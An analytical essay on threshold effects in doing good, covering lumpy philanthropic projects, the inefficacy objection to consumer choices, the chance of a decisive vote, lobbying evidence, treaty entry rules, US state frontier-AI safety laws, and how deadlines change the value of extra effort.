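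The other reply is that averaging over the possible curves gives a smoother one. Carl Shulman, responding to *Concave and convex altruism*, doubted that effective altruism as a whole faces increasing returns, because uncertainty about the cost of the lumpy projects makes expected returns diminish. Moorhouse agrees about the movement as a whole. For a single project, the table above shows that Shulman's argument holds only if the uncertainty is wide compared with the distance to the threshold. Someone who knows the price of a laboratory to within 40% gets very little smoothing.

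Variety among projects also smooths the returns to a foundation's budget, as it does for a research field. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, which means that doubling the money halves the value of the next dollar. But in 2021 it modelled giving through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a flatter curve, on which doubling the money cuts that value by only 23%. Either curve might fit a foundation's whole budget and still be no help to a donor with $10,000 who is considering a project that needs $1 million.

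### Giving where returns increase

The usual advice to give each dollar wherever it does the most good can fail when returns are convex, meaning that each extra dollar adds more than the last. Suppose a steady programme produces 3 units of benefit per $1 million. A new project needs $4 million, achieves nothing with less, and at full funding has a 20% chance of producing 100 units. The fully funded project yields 5 units per $1 million on average, but a donor comparing only the next dollar would never start it. Moorhouse recommends comparing the expected *average* impact at the level of funding that gives each project a good chance. By that measure, a donor with $4 million should choose the new project, and a donor with $1 million and no partners should choose the steady programme.

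Spreading money across projects is also a mistake where returns are increasing. If benefit grows with the square of spending, $10 million in one project produces twice as much as $5 million in each of two. The same logic can favour gambling. If doubling a budget would triple the good it does, a funder who cares only about expected impact should accept any double-or-nothing bet with more than a one in three chance of winning. A bet on red in European roulette, which wins 48.6% of the time, would qualify. Donor lotteries also use this idea. Small donors pool their money, and a random draw picks one of them to direct the whole pot. Shulman argues that it makes little sense for a hundred people with $1,000 each to spend weeks studying charities, but that it may make sense for one person with $100,000.

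Funders who can't reach the threshold alone have to coordinate. *Concave and convex altruism* describes ten people facing the same ten projects, each of which is worthwhile only if everyone picks it. If they chose at random, the chance of all ten picking the same project would be one in a billion. They could look for an obvious favourite, or they could make conditional pledges. A third party would hold the money and return it if the total fell short by a set date, so a donor would risk little by going first.

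Without an agreement, staying out may be a funder's best choice, because a project worth funding at all is usually worth a substantial sum, and a token grant may achieve nothing. But a group of cautious funders can also leave good projects undone. In *The Political Advocacy Paradox*, Parisi (2013) reports a result that he and Dari-Mattiacci derived for political contestants who face increasing returns to effort and can opt out. Their rational strategy is to take part only some of the time, so occasionally nobody takes up a valuable opportunity. Parisi's contestants are rivals, whereas donors to a common cause can avoid some of these losses by using pledges. An unfunded cause may therefore be one that well-informed donors examined and rejected, or one that each would have supported if the others had too.

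## One contributor's chance of making the difference

Pledges help a few large funders who can talk to one another. A small donor, a shopper or a voter is usually one of thousands, and the others will act whatever she does. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, describes her research as an attempt to understand what individuals in such situations have moral reason to do. Much of the debate uses the example of buying a factory-farmed chicken, and its sceptical side rests on the inefficacy objection:

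1. The outcome changes only when the number of contributions crosses a threshold.
2. One contribution almost never takes the total across it.
3. Therefore one contribution does almost no good or harm.

A farm that breeds chickens in large batches won't hatch one fewer because one shopper decides not to buy chicken. This objection is awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because no single purchase seems to cause any suffering even though millions of purchases together cause a lot.

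### A small chance of a large effect

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) accepts that a purchase rarely changes anything but denies that its expected effect is therefore small. In his example, a butcher sells chickens from crates of 25 and orders another crate whenever 25 have been sold. A shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens.

The size of the batch doesn't matter. Suppose a supplier orders 1,000 more chickens for every 1,000 sold. The shopper's pivotal probability, the chance that her purchase changes whether the threshold is reached, is 1 in 1,000. In 999 cases out of 1,000 she has no effect, and in the remaining case she adds 1,000 chickens:

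expected effect = (1/1,000) × 1,000 = 1 chicken

This is also the average effect, since 1,000 purchases lead to 1,000 chickens. She can work it out without knowing the size of the batch.

Kagan then corrects his account, because whether a buyer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not her place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have for 66, so nobody made a difference, including the person who bought the 50th chicken. If exactly 50 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. A buyer's chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25, provided that the total is equally likely to fall anywhere between one multiple of 25 and the next.

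Kagan allows an exception for a shopper with special information. If she knows that 66 other people will buy chickens today and that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25, her purchase has an expected effect of zero. He thinks such cases are rare.

### Buffers and the shopper's position

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, thinks people often know enough to be in roughly this position. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. One more sale changes production only if other customers buy exactly 18,000. If monthly sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance of that is about 1 in 80 billion.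 Buying a shirt then raises expected production by 0.00000006 shirts.

Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar slack. Shops sell out-of-date meat for dog food, and ranchers respond to bad conditions by feeding their cattle less before they change the size of the herd. He thinks the reliability of these buffers matters more than their size. If a shopper can be confident that some slack will absorb her purchase, the chance that it affects the farm is far below the average.

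Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers usually move thresholds further apart rather than removing them. Crossing one is then less likely but has a larger effect. The expected effect falls only if the shopper also knows where she stands between two thresholds. Budolfson tells his readers this about the T-shirts, but Hedden doubts that even industry experts know it about chickens.

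Suppose the supplier orders in batches of 1,000, and the shopper learns roughly how far past a multiple of 1,000 the other purchases will be, whether 0 to 99, 100 to 199, and so on up to 900 to 999. In the first nine of these ten cases, she can't trigger an order. In the 900 to 999 case, she has a 1 in 100 chance of adding 1,000 chickens, so her expected effect is ten chickens. The average over the ten cases is still one chicken, but the information usually lowers her expected effect and occasionally raises it a great deal.

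The forecast also has to be precise. The table gives the expected number of extra chickens when triggers are 1,000 purchases apart and the shopper's forecast of other people's purchases follows a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Forecast centred midway between triggers | Forecast centred on a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 purchases | 0.00003 | 3.99 |
| 250 purchases | 0.43 | 1.60 |
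| 500 purchases | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Once the standard deviation reaches half the distance between triggers, her position between them hardly affects her chance of making the difference. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whom Budolfson quotes, supposes that Americans eat 6.25 billion chickens a year and guesses that the industry responds in steps of 250,000. A step is 0.004% of annual sales, and nobody can forecast sales that closely. On these figures, Kagan's answer therefore holds even for someone who knows in general that buffers exist.

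It can still fail if suppliers keep their triggers away from expected demand, as in Richard's case, where the trigger is 2,000 sales above his usual maximum. A shopper could then know she was far from a trigger without knowing either number. Hedden concedes this but sees little reason to expect it in a global industry with many independent producers, none of whom controls total output.

Budolfson also argues that even if a purchase did raise the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change their herds, because land and feed costs matter more to them. Hedden answers that lower profits discourage investment in later years. A weak response to prices does undermine Kagan's assumption that T purchases lead to T more animals, but it lowers the average effect as well as the marginal one. If a million fewer purchases would lead to only 600,000 fewer chickens, the average effect is 0.6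 chickens per purchase, and a shopper who doesn't know her position should expect the same. Hedden adds that the moral conclusion could hold even if the effect were much smaller. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, an expected effect of about 0.01 is enough.

Budolfson's electricity example is less convincing, because rounding creates thresholds too. He says the saving from turning off the lights at home is lost in the insignificant digits when the company adds up its meter readings. But if the company rounds to the nearest 1,000 units, saving one unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering the rounded figure by 1,000.

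Where a buffer does make individual action pointless, a small group may face the same problem. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post, asks how many people would need to change their behaviour to get through the buffer. If Richard has sold 15,000 shirts, about 3,000 extra customers could bring him to his trigger, and together they would cause him to print 5,000 more. A campaign that could recruit only 100 would achieve almost nothing, so its organisers would have as little reason to act as a lone customer.

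### Harms without a clear threshold

Both sides of the chicken debate assume that thresholds exist, but Nefsky questions whether every collective harm has one. The standard test case, which Kagan adapts from Derek Parfit, is a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel, but all 1,000 together cause agony. Kagan argues that the case is impossible as described. If someone asked the victim after each switch whether he was in pain, his answer would have to change after one of them, and that switch would have made a perceptible difference.

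Nefsky objects that this only dismisses the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how removing single grains can turn a heap into something that isn't a heap. Hedden argues instead that if each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first, which it isn't. Some switch must therefore increase the pain, even if the victim can't tell which. This seems stronger than Kagan's version because it doesn't depend on what the victim can report. Hedden still denies that every collective problem has a threshold, because two neighbouring outcomes might not be equally good even though neither is better.

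Nefsky's doubts also extend to cases with clear thresholds. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she is sceptical that expected value helps when a person has only an extremely small chance of making a difference. She relies here on Budolfson's buffers, so her objection in these cases is only as strong as his evidence about the shopper's position. But she doesn't conclude that individual action is pointless, and one of her papers is titled "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference".

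### The measured case: voting

Voters know much more about their position than shoppers do, because the threshold is half the votes and polls show roughly how far away it is. In a US presidential election, a state nearly always gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. One person's vote decides the presidency only if her state would otherwise be tied and its electoral votes settle the national result.

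In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) multiplied the chances of these two events, using forecasts made a week before the 2008 election. A vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where the chance was highest. The national average was 1 in 60 million. About 131 million people voted, so Kagan's reasoning would give each vote an equal share of one election, or a 1 in 131 million chance, which is roughly half the national average.

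The averages conceal enormous differences between states. An analyst who uses the name pakremp applied the same method to the 2016 election:

| State | Chance that its electoral votes are critical | Chance of a tie if they are | Chance that one vote is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
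| Oklahoma | 3% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 30 billion |

California was the state most likely to be critical, but its result was so predictable that a vote there was about 7,000 times less likely to decide the election than a vote in New Hampshire. The Monkey Cage's *Why it can be rational to vote* (2018) gives "at best, 1 in a million" for a battleground state, which matches the 2016 estimates and is ten times the highest figure for 2008. It also assumes that the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion in total. A vote for that candidate with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election has an expected value to the country of $3,000, compared with about $4 for a vote in California in 2016.

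Some older calculations give far smaller chances, even for close races. Suppose each of a million voters independently has a 51% chance of choosing the favourite. The chance of a tie is then about 10⁻⁹⁰, because random variation among a million people almost never cancels an expected lead of 20,000 votes. But nobody knows the figure exactly. If 51% is a forecast with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 57,000. Gelman and King warn that models built without data, which typically assume independence, have led to mistaken conclusions. This largely answers a complaint in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On the probability of being decisive* (2012) that Gelman had not explained where the rival formula goes wrong.

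Pivotal probability falls sharply when the expected lead is large compared with the error in the forecast. If the favourite is expected to get 60% and the standard deviation is still two points, the chance of a tie under a normal distribution is 1 in 13 billion. The distribution used for the 2016 estimates gives more weight to extreme errors, and with the same spread the chance would be about 1 in 7.5 million. The figures for safe states therefore depend heavily on the assumed chance of a huge polling error, so Oklahoma's 1 in 30 billion is much less certain than New Hampshire's 1 in 1 million.

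*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) reports Toby Ord's proof of a lower limit that avoids most of this modelling. The proof covers elections without an electoral college and assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. If there are n voters and the underdog has a probability p of winning, the chance of being decisive is at least about 2p/n. This is because the probability density falls steadily on each side of the peak, so at the 50% mark it can't be lower than its average over the side without the peak. In an even race the limit is 1/n. With a million voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance, it is 1 in 5 million. The limit guarantees little in California, where p is close to zero.

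Recounts can blur the threshold for winning an election, but this needn't change the expected effect of one vote, even if no single vote can decide the result. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, a recount and court challenges turned a deficit of 215 votes into a winning margin of 312. Suppose that a candidate's chance of surviving a recount rises evenly from 0% to 100% over 1,000 possible vote totals. One vote is then 1,000 times as likely to matter as it would be with a sharp threshold, but when it does, it changes the chance of winning by only a thousandth.

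### When the average equals the marginal effect

Let V(k) be the value of the outcome when k people contribute, out of n who could. The average effect of a contribution is

[V(n) − V(0)] / n

This equals the average of the n separate steps V(k + 1) − V(k), with each step given the same weight, 1/n. A contributor should instead weight each step by P(k), her probability that exactly k others contribute:

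expected marginal effect = sum over k of P(k) × [V(k + 1) − V(k)]

The two are equal exactly when P(k) is uncorrelated with the size of the step across the n possible values of k. This is true if every step is the same size, as is roughly the case for cash transfers, or if every value of k is equally likely. With a single threshold at T contributions, only one step has any value, and the condition becomes P(T − 1) = 1/n. If T is uncertain, P(T − 1) is replaced by the chance that the others' contributions total one short of T, whatever T turns out to be. For a supplier who orders N more chickens after every N sales, the two are equal when the chance that other sales total one short of a multiple of N is 1/N.

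The same condition limits what a small donor can infer from "fraction solved per doubling", which averages over a large block of contributions. Suppose that doubling spending from $10 million to $20 million has a 10% chance of solving a problem. A donor's $1,000 is one ten-thousandth of the increase, so its proportional share of that chance is 0.001%. If her $1,000 is the only addition and beliefs about difficulty are log-uniform, the true chance is 1.44 times as large, because earlier dollars are more likely to be decisive than later ones. If the 10% is instead the chance that the threshold is exactly $20 million, her $1,000 cannot be decisive unless other donors supply the rest.

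## Laws and treaties as all-or-nothing wins

A vote on a bill, like an election, has a fixed threshold that separates winning from losing. But an election has thousands or millions of voters, while a legislature may have only a hundred, and an organised campaign can hope to sway several legislators at once. Since other events also affect the count, the campaign's effect is a change in the probability that the bill passes.

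### The chance that a bill passes

Suppose a bill needs b votes and its supporters expect s. Chance events, such as a scandal or a recession, then add or remove a random number of votes. If that number follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of σ, then

chance of passage = Φ((s − b)/σ)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. If doubling the campaign adds k expected votes, it raises the chance of passage by

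Φ((s + k − b)/σ) − Φ((s − b)/σ)

The table assumes that a doubling adds two votes and that σ is five.

| Expected votes, relative to the bar | Chance of passage now | Gain from doubling the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 15 short | 0.1% | 0.3 points |
| 10 short | 2.3% | 3.2 points |
| 5 short | 15.9% | 11.6 points |
| 1 short | 42.1% | 15.9 points |
| 5 over | 84.1% | 7.8 points |
| 15 over | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

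The doubling wins two votes in every row, but it is worth about 48 times as much when the bill is one vote short as when it is 15 short. A tractability figure for lobbying therefore applies only to a particular bill at a particular moment.

The outcome of a vote is much less certain years in advance. If σ is ten, doubling the campaign adds 3.0 points instead of 0.3 for a bill that is 15 votes short, and 8.0 points instead of 15.9 for a bill that is one vote short. Early work on a bill that is far short of passing is more reasonable than it appears from the table, as long as the effect lasts until the vote.

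A campaign's draft text and contacts may lose their value before they can be used, because votes come only at certain times. A bill that the US Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term lapses and must be reintroduced. Some opportunities follow a timetable, as when a law expires and needs renewal. Others follow a disaster or a change of government. The political scientist John Kingdon called such openings "policy windows". Suppose there is a 20% chance that a window will open while the campaign's text and contacts are still useful, and that doubling the campaign would add 15 percentage points to the chance of passage in that case. Doubling it would then add 3 points to the overall chance of passage. If the window opens after the campaign's allies have left office, the doubling may add nothing.

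### What money buys in Washington

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) drew a random sample of organisations from US lobbying records, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each what issue he or she had worked on most recently. This avoided starting from a famous victory, as most accounts of lobbying do. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years.

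Policy had changed on 30 of the issues after two years and on 40 after four. The researchers judged 27 of those 40 changes significant and 13 modest. This supports the view that political gains are lumpy, since policy stayed the same on most issues but usually changed a lot when it changed at all.

Richer sides had little advantage. The side with more of a given resource got what it wanted on 45% to 56% of issues, depending on the resource. In their summary of the published book, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) say that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. The effect in the first two years was larger in a statistical model that took account of opponents' resources and the government's position. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised predicted success from 17% to 32% for those seeking change,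 and from 76% to 94% for those defending existing policy. After four years, the effect for those seeking change was indistinguishable from zero.

The president's position mattered at least as much. If the administration opposed a change, the change's predicted chance of success fell from 24% to 6%. If the administration wanted the change, the defenders' chance of stopping it fell from 88% to 29%.

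None of these figures is a return per doubling, because a shift in percentile doesn't correspond to a fixed multiple of spending. They also don't show what would happen if one side spent more, since its opponents might respond. Baumgartner and colleagues found that well-funded campaigns tended to face well-funded opposition, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. If votes depend on the ratio of the two sides' budgets and both budgets double, the expected vote doesn't change. Anyone estimating the value of doubling political spending therefore has to specify whether the other side doubles its spending too.

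Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tried to isolate the effect of money. She tracked 538 energy policies through the 2007–2008 Congress, treating each provision separately because provisions move between bills. For example, a solar tax credit from a failed energy bill became law as part of the financial industry bailout.

Only 45 of the policies, or 8.4%, became law. Four industry coalitions, for coal, oil and gas, nuclear power and renewables, all lobbied on 188 of them, and 22.9% of those passed. Of the other 350, 0.6% passed. Part of this nearly fortyfold difference arises because companies lobby most on proposals that already have a chance, so Kang built a model in which each coalition decides whether to lobby and how much to spend. In this model, lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by an average of only 0.054 percentage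 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.415.

Kang reports in her introduction that a group lobbying alone would need at least $3 million to change a policy's chances by 1.2 points. The detailed results show that this figure applies to opponents, and its confidence interval just includes zero. For supporters, spending $3 million changes the chances by at most 0.05 points. Her formula implies that doubling supporters' spending from $1.5 million to $3 million adds about 0.009 points. This is below the lowest score in 80,000 Hours' rubric, 0.01% per doubling, and far below Kwa's range of 1% to 100%.

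Yet Kang estimates that lobbying earned average returns of 137% to 152%. Both results can hold because the policies were worth so much. The coal coalition spent an average of about $292,000 lobbying on each policy, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it. At those averages, a shift of 0.09 percentage points would produce a return of 146%. Someone who screened causes by tractability alone would have rejected a very profitable activity.

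The estimate of the return is less certain than the estimate of the tiny effect on enactment, because lobbying reports do not show how much a group spent on each policy. Kang inferred it by assuming that every coalition spends until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of benefit, so the high average return is no reason to expect a profit from *extra* spending. One check supports her estimates. The average budget among 27 policies with a stated budget, mostly for renewable energy, was $736 million, close to the $770 million at which the model values a policy that directly concerns renewables. The model fits badly for policies without any lobbying, predicting that 5.4% would pass when none did. Kang also warns that the study takes the list of proposals as given, so it leaves out any lobbying that affects which ideas reach Congress.

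Most of Kang's policies were far from passing, and 387 of the 538 died before reaching the floor of either chamber. Under the passage model, money does little in such cases and much more in a close contest. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied a close contest, the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which narrowly passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and died in the Senate. According to emLab, an environmental research group in California, they found that lobbying on all sides lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, at an expected social cost of $60 billion. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports a drop from 55% to 42%, near the middle of the model's curve. The contrast with Kang's results fits the model, but the studies differ in their methods as well as their bills, and researchers chose Waxman–Markey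 because it was important.

The two larger studies seem to disagree about persistence, but they tracked different things. The 98-issue study followed whole issues, on which a new proposal can succeed after an old one fails. The number of issues on which policy had changed rose by ten in the second two years, and lobbying on 62 of the issues lasted at least six years. Kang followed particular proposals. Of the 493 that failed in the Congress Kang studied, only two became law in the next four years. Both concerned oil spills and passed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 created an opportunity that no lobbyist had planned. Campaigners who stay with an issue may therefore have better prospects than those who stay with a particular proposal.

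### Treaties with a written threshold

Treaties often state their own thresholds. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. All of them had nuclear power or research reactors when diplomats wrote the text. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, leaving 35 of the 44. Besides Russia, the missing states are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Campaigners have about 80% of the ratifications they need, but the treaty has no legal force.

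Suppose that each of the nine missing states had an independent 50% chance of ratifying within some period. The chance that all nine would ratify is 1 in 512. Securing one state's ratification would raise it to 1 in 256, a gain of about 0.2 percentage points. If eight had already ratified, securing the ninth would add 50 points, or 256 times as much, though that situation may never arise. The states' decisions are unlikely to be independent, however. If China were certain to make the same choice as the United States, securing the United States would be worth twice as much as in the first calculation.

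The Paris Agreement on climate change had an entry rule that was easier to meet. At least 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions had to join, but the rule didn't specify which ones. The United States and China, which accounted for about 38% of emissions in the official count, joined in September 2016. The European Union's ratification in October took the total past the threshold, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than 11 months after countries adopted it. No single country could block it, although without both of the largest emitters, it would have needed countries that produced almost 90% of the remaining emissions. These two cases suggest that work on a treaty's entry rule during drafting could be worth more than years of work on ratification.

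In both cases, legal force and practical value come at different times. The test-ban treaty's preparatory organisation already runs a worldwide monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The Paris Agreement's entry into force did not cut emissions by itself, because each country sets its own target. An analyst who treated entry into force as the whole problem would undervalue the test-ban treaty before it enters into force and overvalue the Paris Agreement after it did.

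### Whether a law is really one step

The recent history of frontier AI law, which covers developers of the most capable models, shows that much can happen before and after a vote. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to adopt safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

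The failed bill, SB 1047, probably helped to bring about a later law, though California might have passed a transparency law without it. A simple pass-or-fail model leaves out this effect and treats the campaign as having achieved nothing. Newsom convened a group of experts whose report recommended more transparency, and Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it omits the shutdown and audit requirements in SB 1047.

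New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

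Copying can also fail. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent in 2026, but the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) says that its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back, so the loss may be temporary.

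The wins may also be temporary, because Congress can override state laws, a power known as preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws states have passed.

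Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws *less* strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and a future one might cancel the state laws or build on them.

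The AI company Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill borrows language from California's laws and would override some state laws on incident reporting and outside evaluation. If it passed, California's campaigners could both lose part of their statute and see its wording apply to the whole country.

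A better estimate of a campaign's value allows for these later events:

expected gain = change in the chance of passage × (W − L)

W and L are the expected values of the world after the bill passes and after it fails. Suppose a law would be worth 100 units if it survived, but there is a 25% chance that a higher authority will soon cancel it, so W is 75. If the bill fails, there is a 50% chance of a weaker law worth 40 units, so L is 20. Passing the bill is then worth W − L, or 55 units, and a doubling that adds 10 points to its chance of passing is worth 5.5 units instead of 10. A campaign that also improves the fallback, as the one for SB 1047 may have done, deserves extra credit for raising L.

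Enforcement also affects W. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Most of the law's effect may have to come from publicity, or from companies that prefer to comply rather than dispute the law.

Officials can also undo a win without a vote in the legislature. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a 1997 legal opinion from the Interior Department that limited the land available for processing ore at mines. The mining industry tried to get Congress to reverse the opinion but won an exemption for only one mine. The next administration then rescinded the opinion.

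### Who gets the credit

Several groups usually work for the same bill, and the obvious test of each one's impact is whether the bill would have passed without it. Suppose 51 votes are enough, the bill gets 54, and four groups each won three of those votes. If any one group had stayed out, the bill would still have passed with 51, so by this test none of them made a difference, even though the bill would have failed if any two had stayed out. If the bill had passed with exactly 51 votes, every group could have claimed full credit.

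Using probabilities from before the vote makes the accounts less extreme but doesn't make them add up. Suppose the same four groups, each worth three expected votes, move a bill from six votes below the threshold to six above it, and σ is again five. Together they raise its chance of passing from 11.5% to 88.5%, a gain of 77 points. Removing any one group lowers the chance by 15.9 points, so the four individual contributions add up to only 64 points. The other 13 points belong to the groups jointly. One way to divide the whole gain is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each group's contribution over every order in which the groups could have joined. It gives each group 19.2 points.

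The Shapley value is a fair way to share credit, but a donor deciding whether to keep one group going should use 15.9 points, because the chance would fall by that much if the group closed. If another funder would replace the donor's money, the figure is lower still. A donor considering a fifth group needs a new calculation, because a fifth group that also won three votes would raise the chance by only about 8 points, from 88.5% to 96.4%, even though the coalition's record would look excellent.

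Credit is harder to assign when someone outside the coalition takes the decisive step. In one of the 98 cases, the activist group ACT UP, which had no lobbyists, joined other citizen groups in seeking cheaper generic AIDS drugs for Africa. Large drug companies opposed them. Congress dropped the provision the groups wanted, and President Clinton then put it in place by executive order. Baumgartner and colleagues treat this as evidence of the president's power. The outcome doesn't show whether the activists persuaded him or he already agreed with them.

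A single success is weak evidence that a strategy works, especially if people noticed the strategy because it succeeded. Suppose a foundation supports 20 bills, each with a 5% chance of passing with or without its help. There is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and that campaign would look like a success. But if each grant does add a 5% chance of a large win, there is still a 60% chance that ten grants produce nothing, and a foundation that judged the strategy by results would probably drop it. To learn whether its grants help, the foundation would need to record each bill's estimated chance before making a grant, count the failures, and compare the results with similar bills it did not support.

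## What a deadline does to the value of a doubling

A bill that is still in committee when Congress's two-year term ends has run out of time as well as votes. The model of unknown difficulty leaves out time, but adding a deadline takes only one more condition. Let S be the stock, the work that people have accumulated so far, and let r be the flow, the work they add each year. If the flow is constant, the total at a deadline T years away is

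Z(T) = S + r × T

The chance of success is then F(Z(T)), the probability that the difficulty, D, is no greater than Z(T).

Suppose researchers have spent 2,000 researcher-years on a problem without solving it and add 1,000 more each year. Beliefs about D are log-uniform up to 1,000,000. D must be above 2,000, so the remaining range spans a factor of 500, or almost nine doublings. If the deadline is two years away, the total will reach 4,000 and the chance of success is 11.2%. If it is ten years away, the total will reach 12,000 and the chance is 28.8%.

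### Which quantity doubles

"Doubling the resources" could now mean several things. The table shows how many percentage points each version adds to the chance of solving the problem in time.

| What doubles | Extra researcher-years, 2-year deadline | Gain | Extra researcher-years, 10-year deadline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total work by the deadline | 4,000 | 11.2 | 12,000 | 11.2 |
| Flow in every year until the deadline | 2,000 | 6.5 | 10,000 | 9.8 |
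| Today's stock | 2,000 | 6.5 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| Flow in the first year only | 1,000 | 3.6 | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| Nothing (one extra researcher-year) | 1 | 0.0040 | 1 | 0.0013 |

Only the first row behaves like the logarithmic model, in which every doubling is worth the same. But doubling the present rate of effort doesn't double the total at the deadline, because the amount of work already done stays the same. To double the total, the rate would have to triple with two years left, or rise to 2.2 times its present level with ten years left.

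Doubling the budget from now until the deadline is the same as doubling the flow in every year, provided that the flow would otherwise be constant. The gain is

ln[(S + 2rT) / (S + rT)] / ln(y/S)

where y is the highest plausible difficulty. When T is small, the old stock makes up most of the total and a larger flow barely changes it. With one month left, doubling the flow adds only 0.6 points. As T grows, the new work swamps the old and the gain approaches 11.2 points, the value of a full doubling.

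The 80,000 Hours rubric does not specify how long a doubling of effort lasts. It scores neglectedness by annual spending or the number of full-time staff, which are flows, and its users then estimate what doubling that effort would achieve. In the ten-year case, a doubling that lasts until the deadline is worth more than seven times as much as one that lasts a year. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has no general way to handle problems that will receive much more effort in future, and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today.

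Fields with the same flow can also have different stocks. A field that has always grown by 10% a year has accumulated about ten years' worth of its present flow, by Cotton-Barratt's approximation. If the stock in the example were 10,000 researcher-years instead of 2,000, doubling the flow would add 3.3 points with a two-year deadline and 8.8 with a ten-year one. So a last-minute surge adds more in a young field than in an old one, other things being equal.

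### Why less time can make each unit worth more

A shorter deadline lowers the value of doubling the flow from 9.8 points to 6.5, but it triples the value of one extra researcher-year. The doubling buys five times as much work when the deadline is ten years away. Each unit of that work counts for less, because it joins a larger total:

gain from one researcher-year = 1 / (Z(T) × ln(y/S))

An analyst who compared the two cases by "fraction solved per doubling" would rank the ten-year problem higher. But if solving either problem in time were equally valuable, a donor with enough money for one researcher would do more good on the two-year problem, even though it is still less likely to be solved.

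Someone who doesn't know which deadline applies can average the two figures. If the two deadlines are equally likely, one researcher-year adds 0.0027 points on average, and three-quarters of that comes from the chance that the deadline is near.

The difference widens if the field is growing. If the flow rises by 20% a year, the total in ten years would be about 28,000 researcher-years, and one more researcher-year would add only 0.0006 points, compared with 0.0038 with two years left. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord makes this argument about AI safety and governance, which he expects to be more neglected now than later. He thinks the effect can outweigh the risk that a slow project finishes too late.

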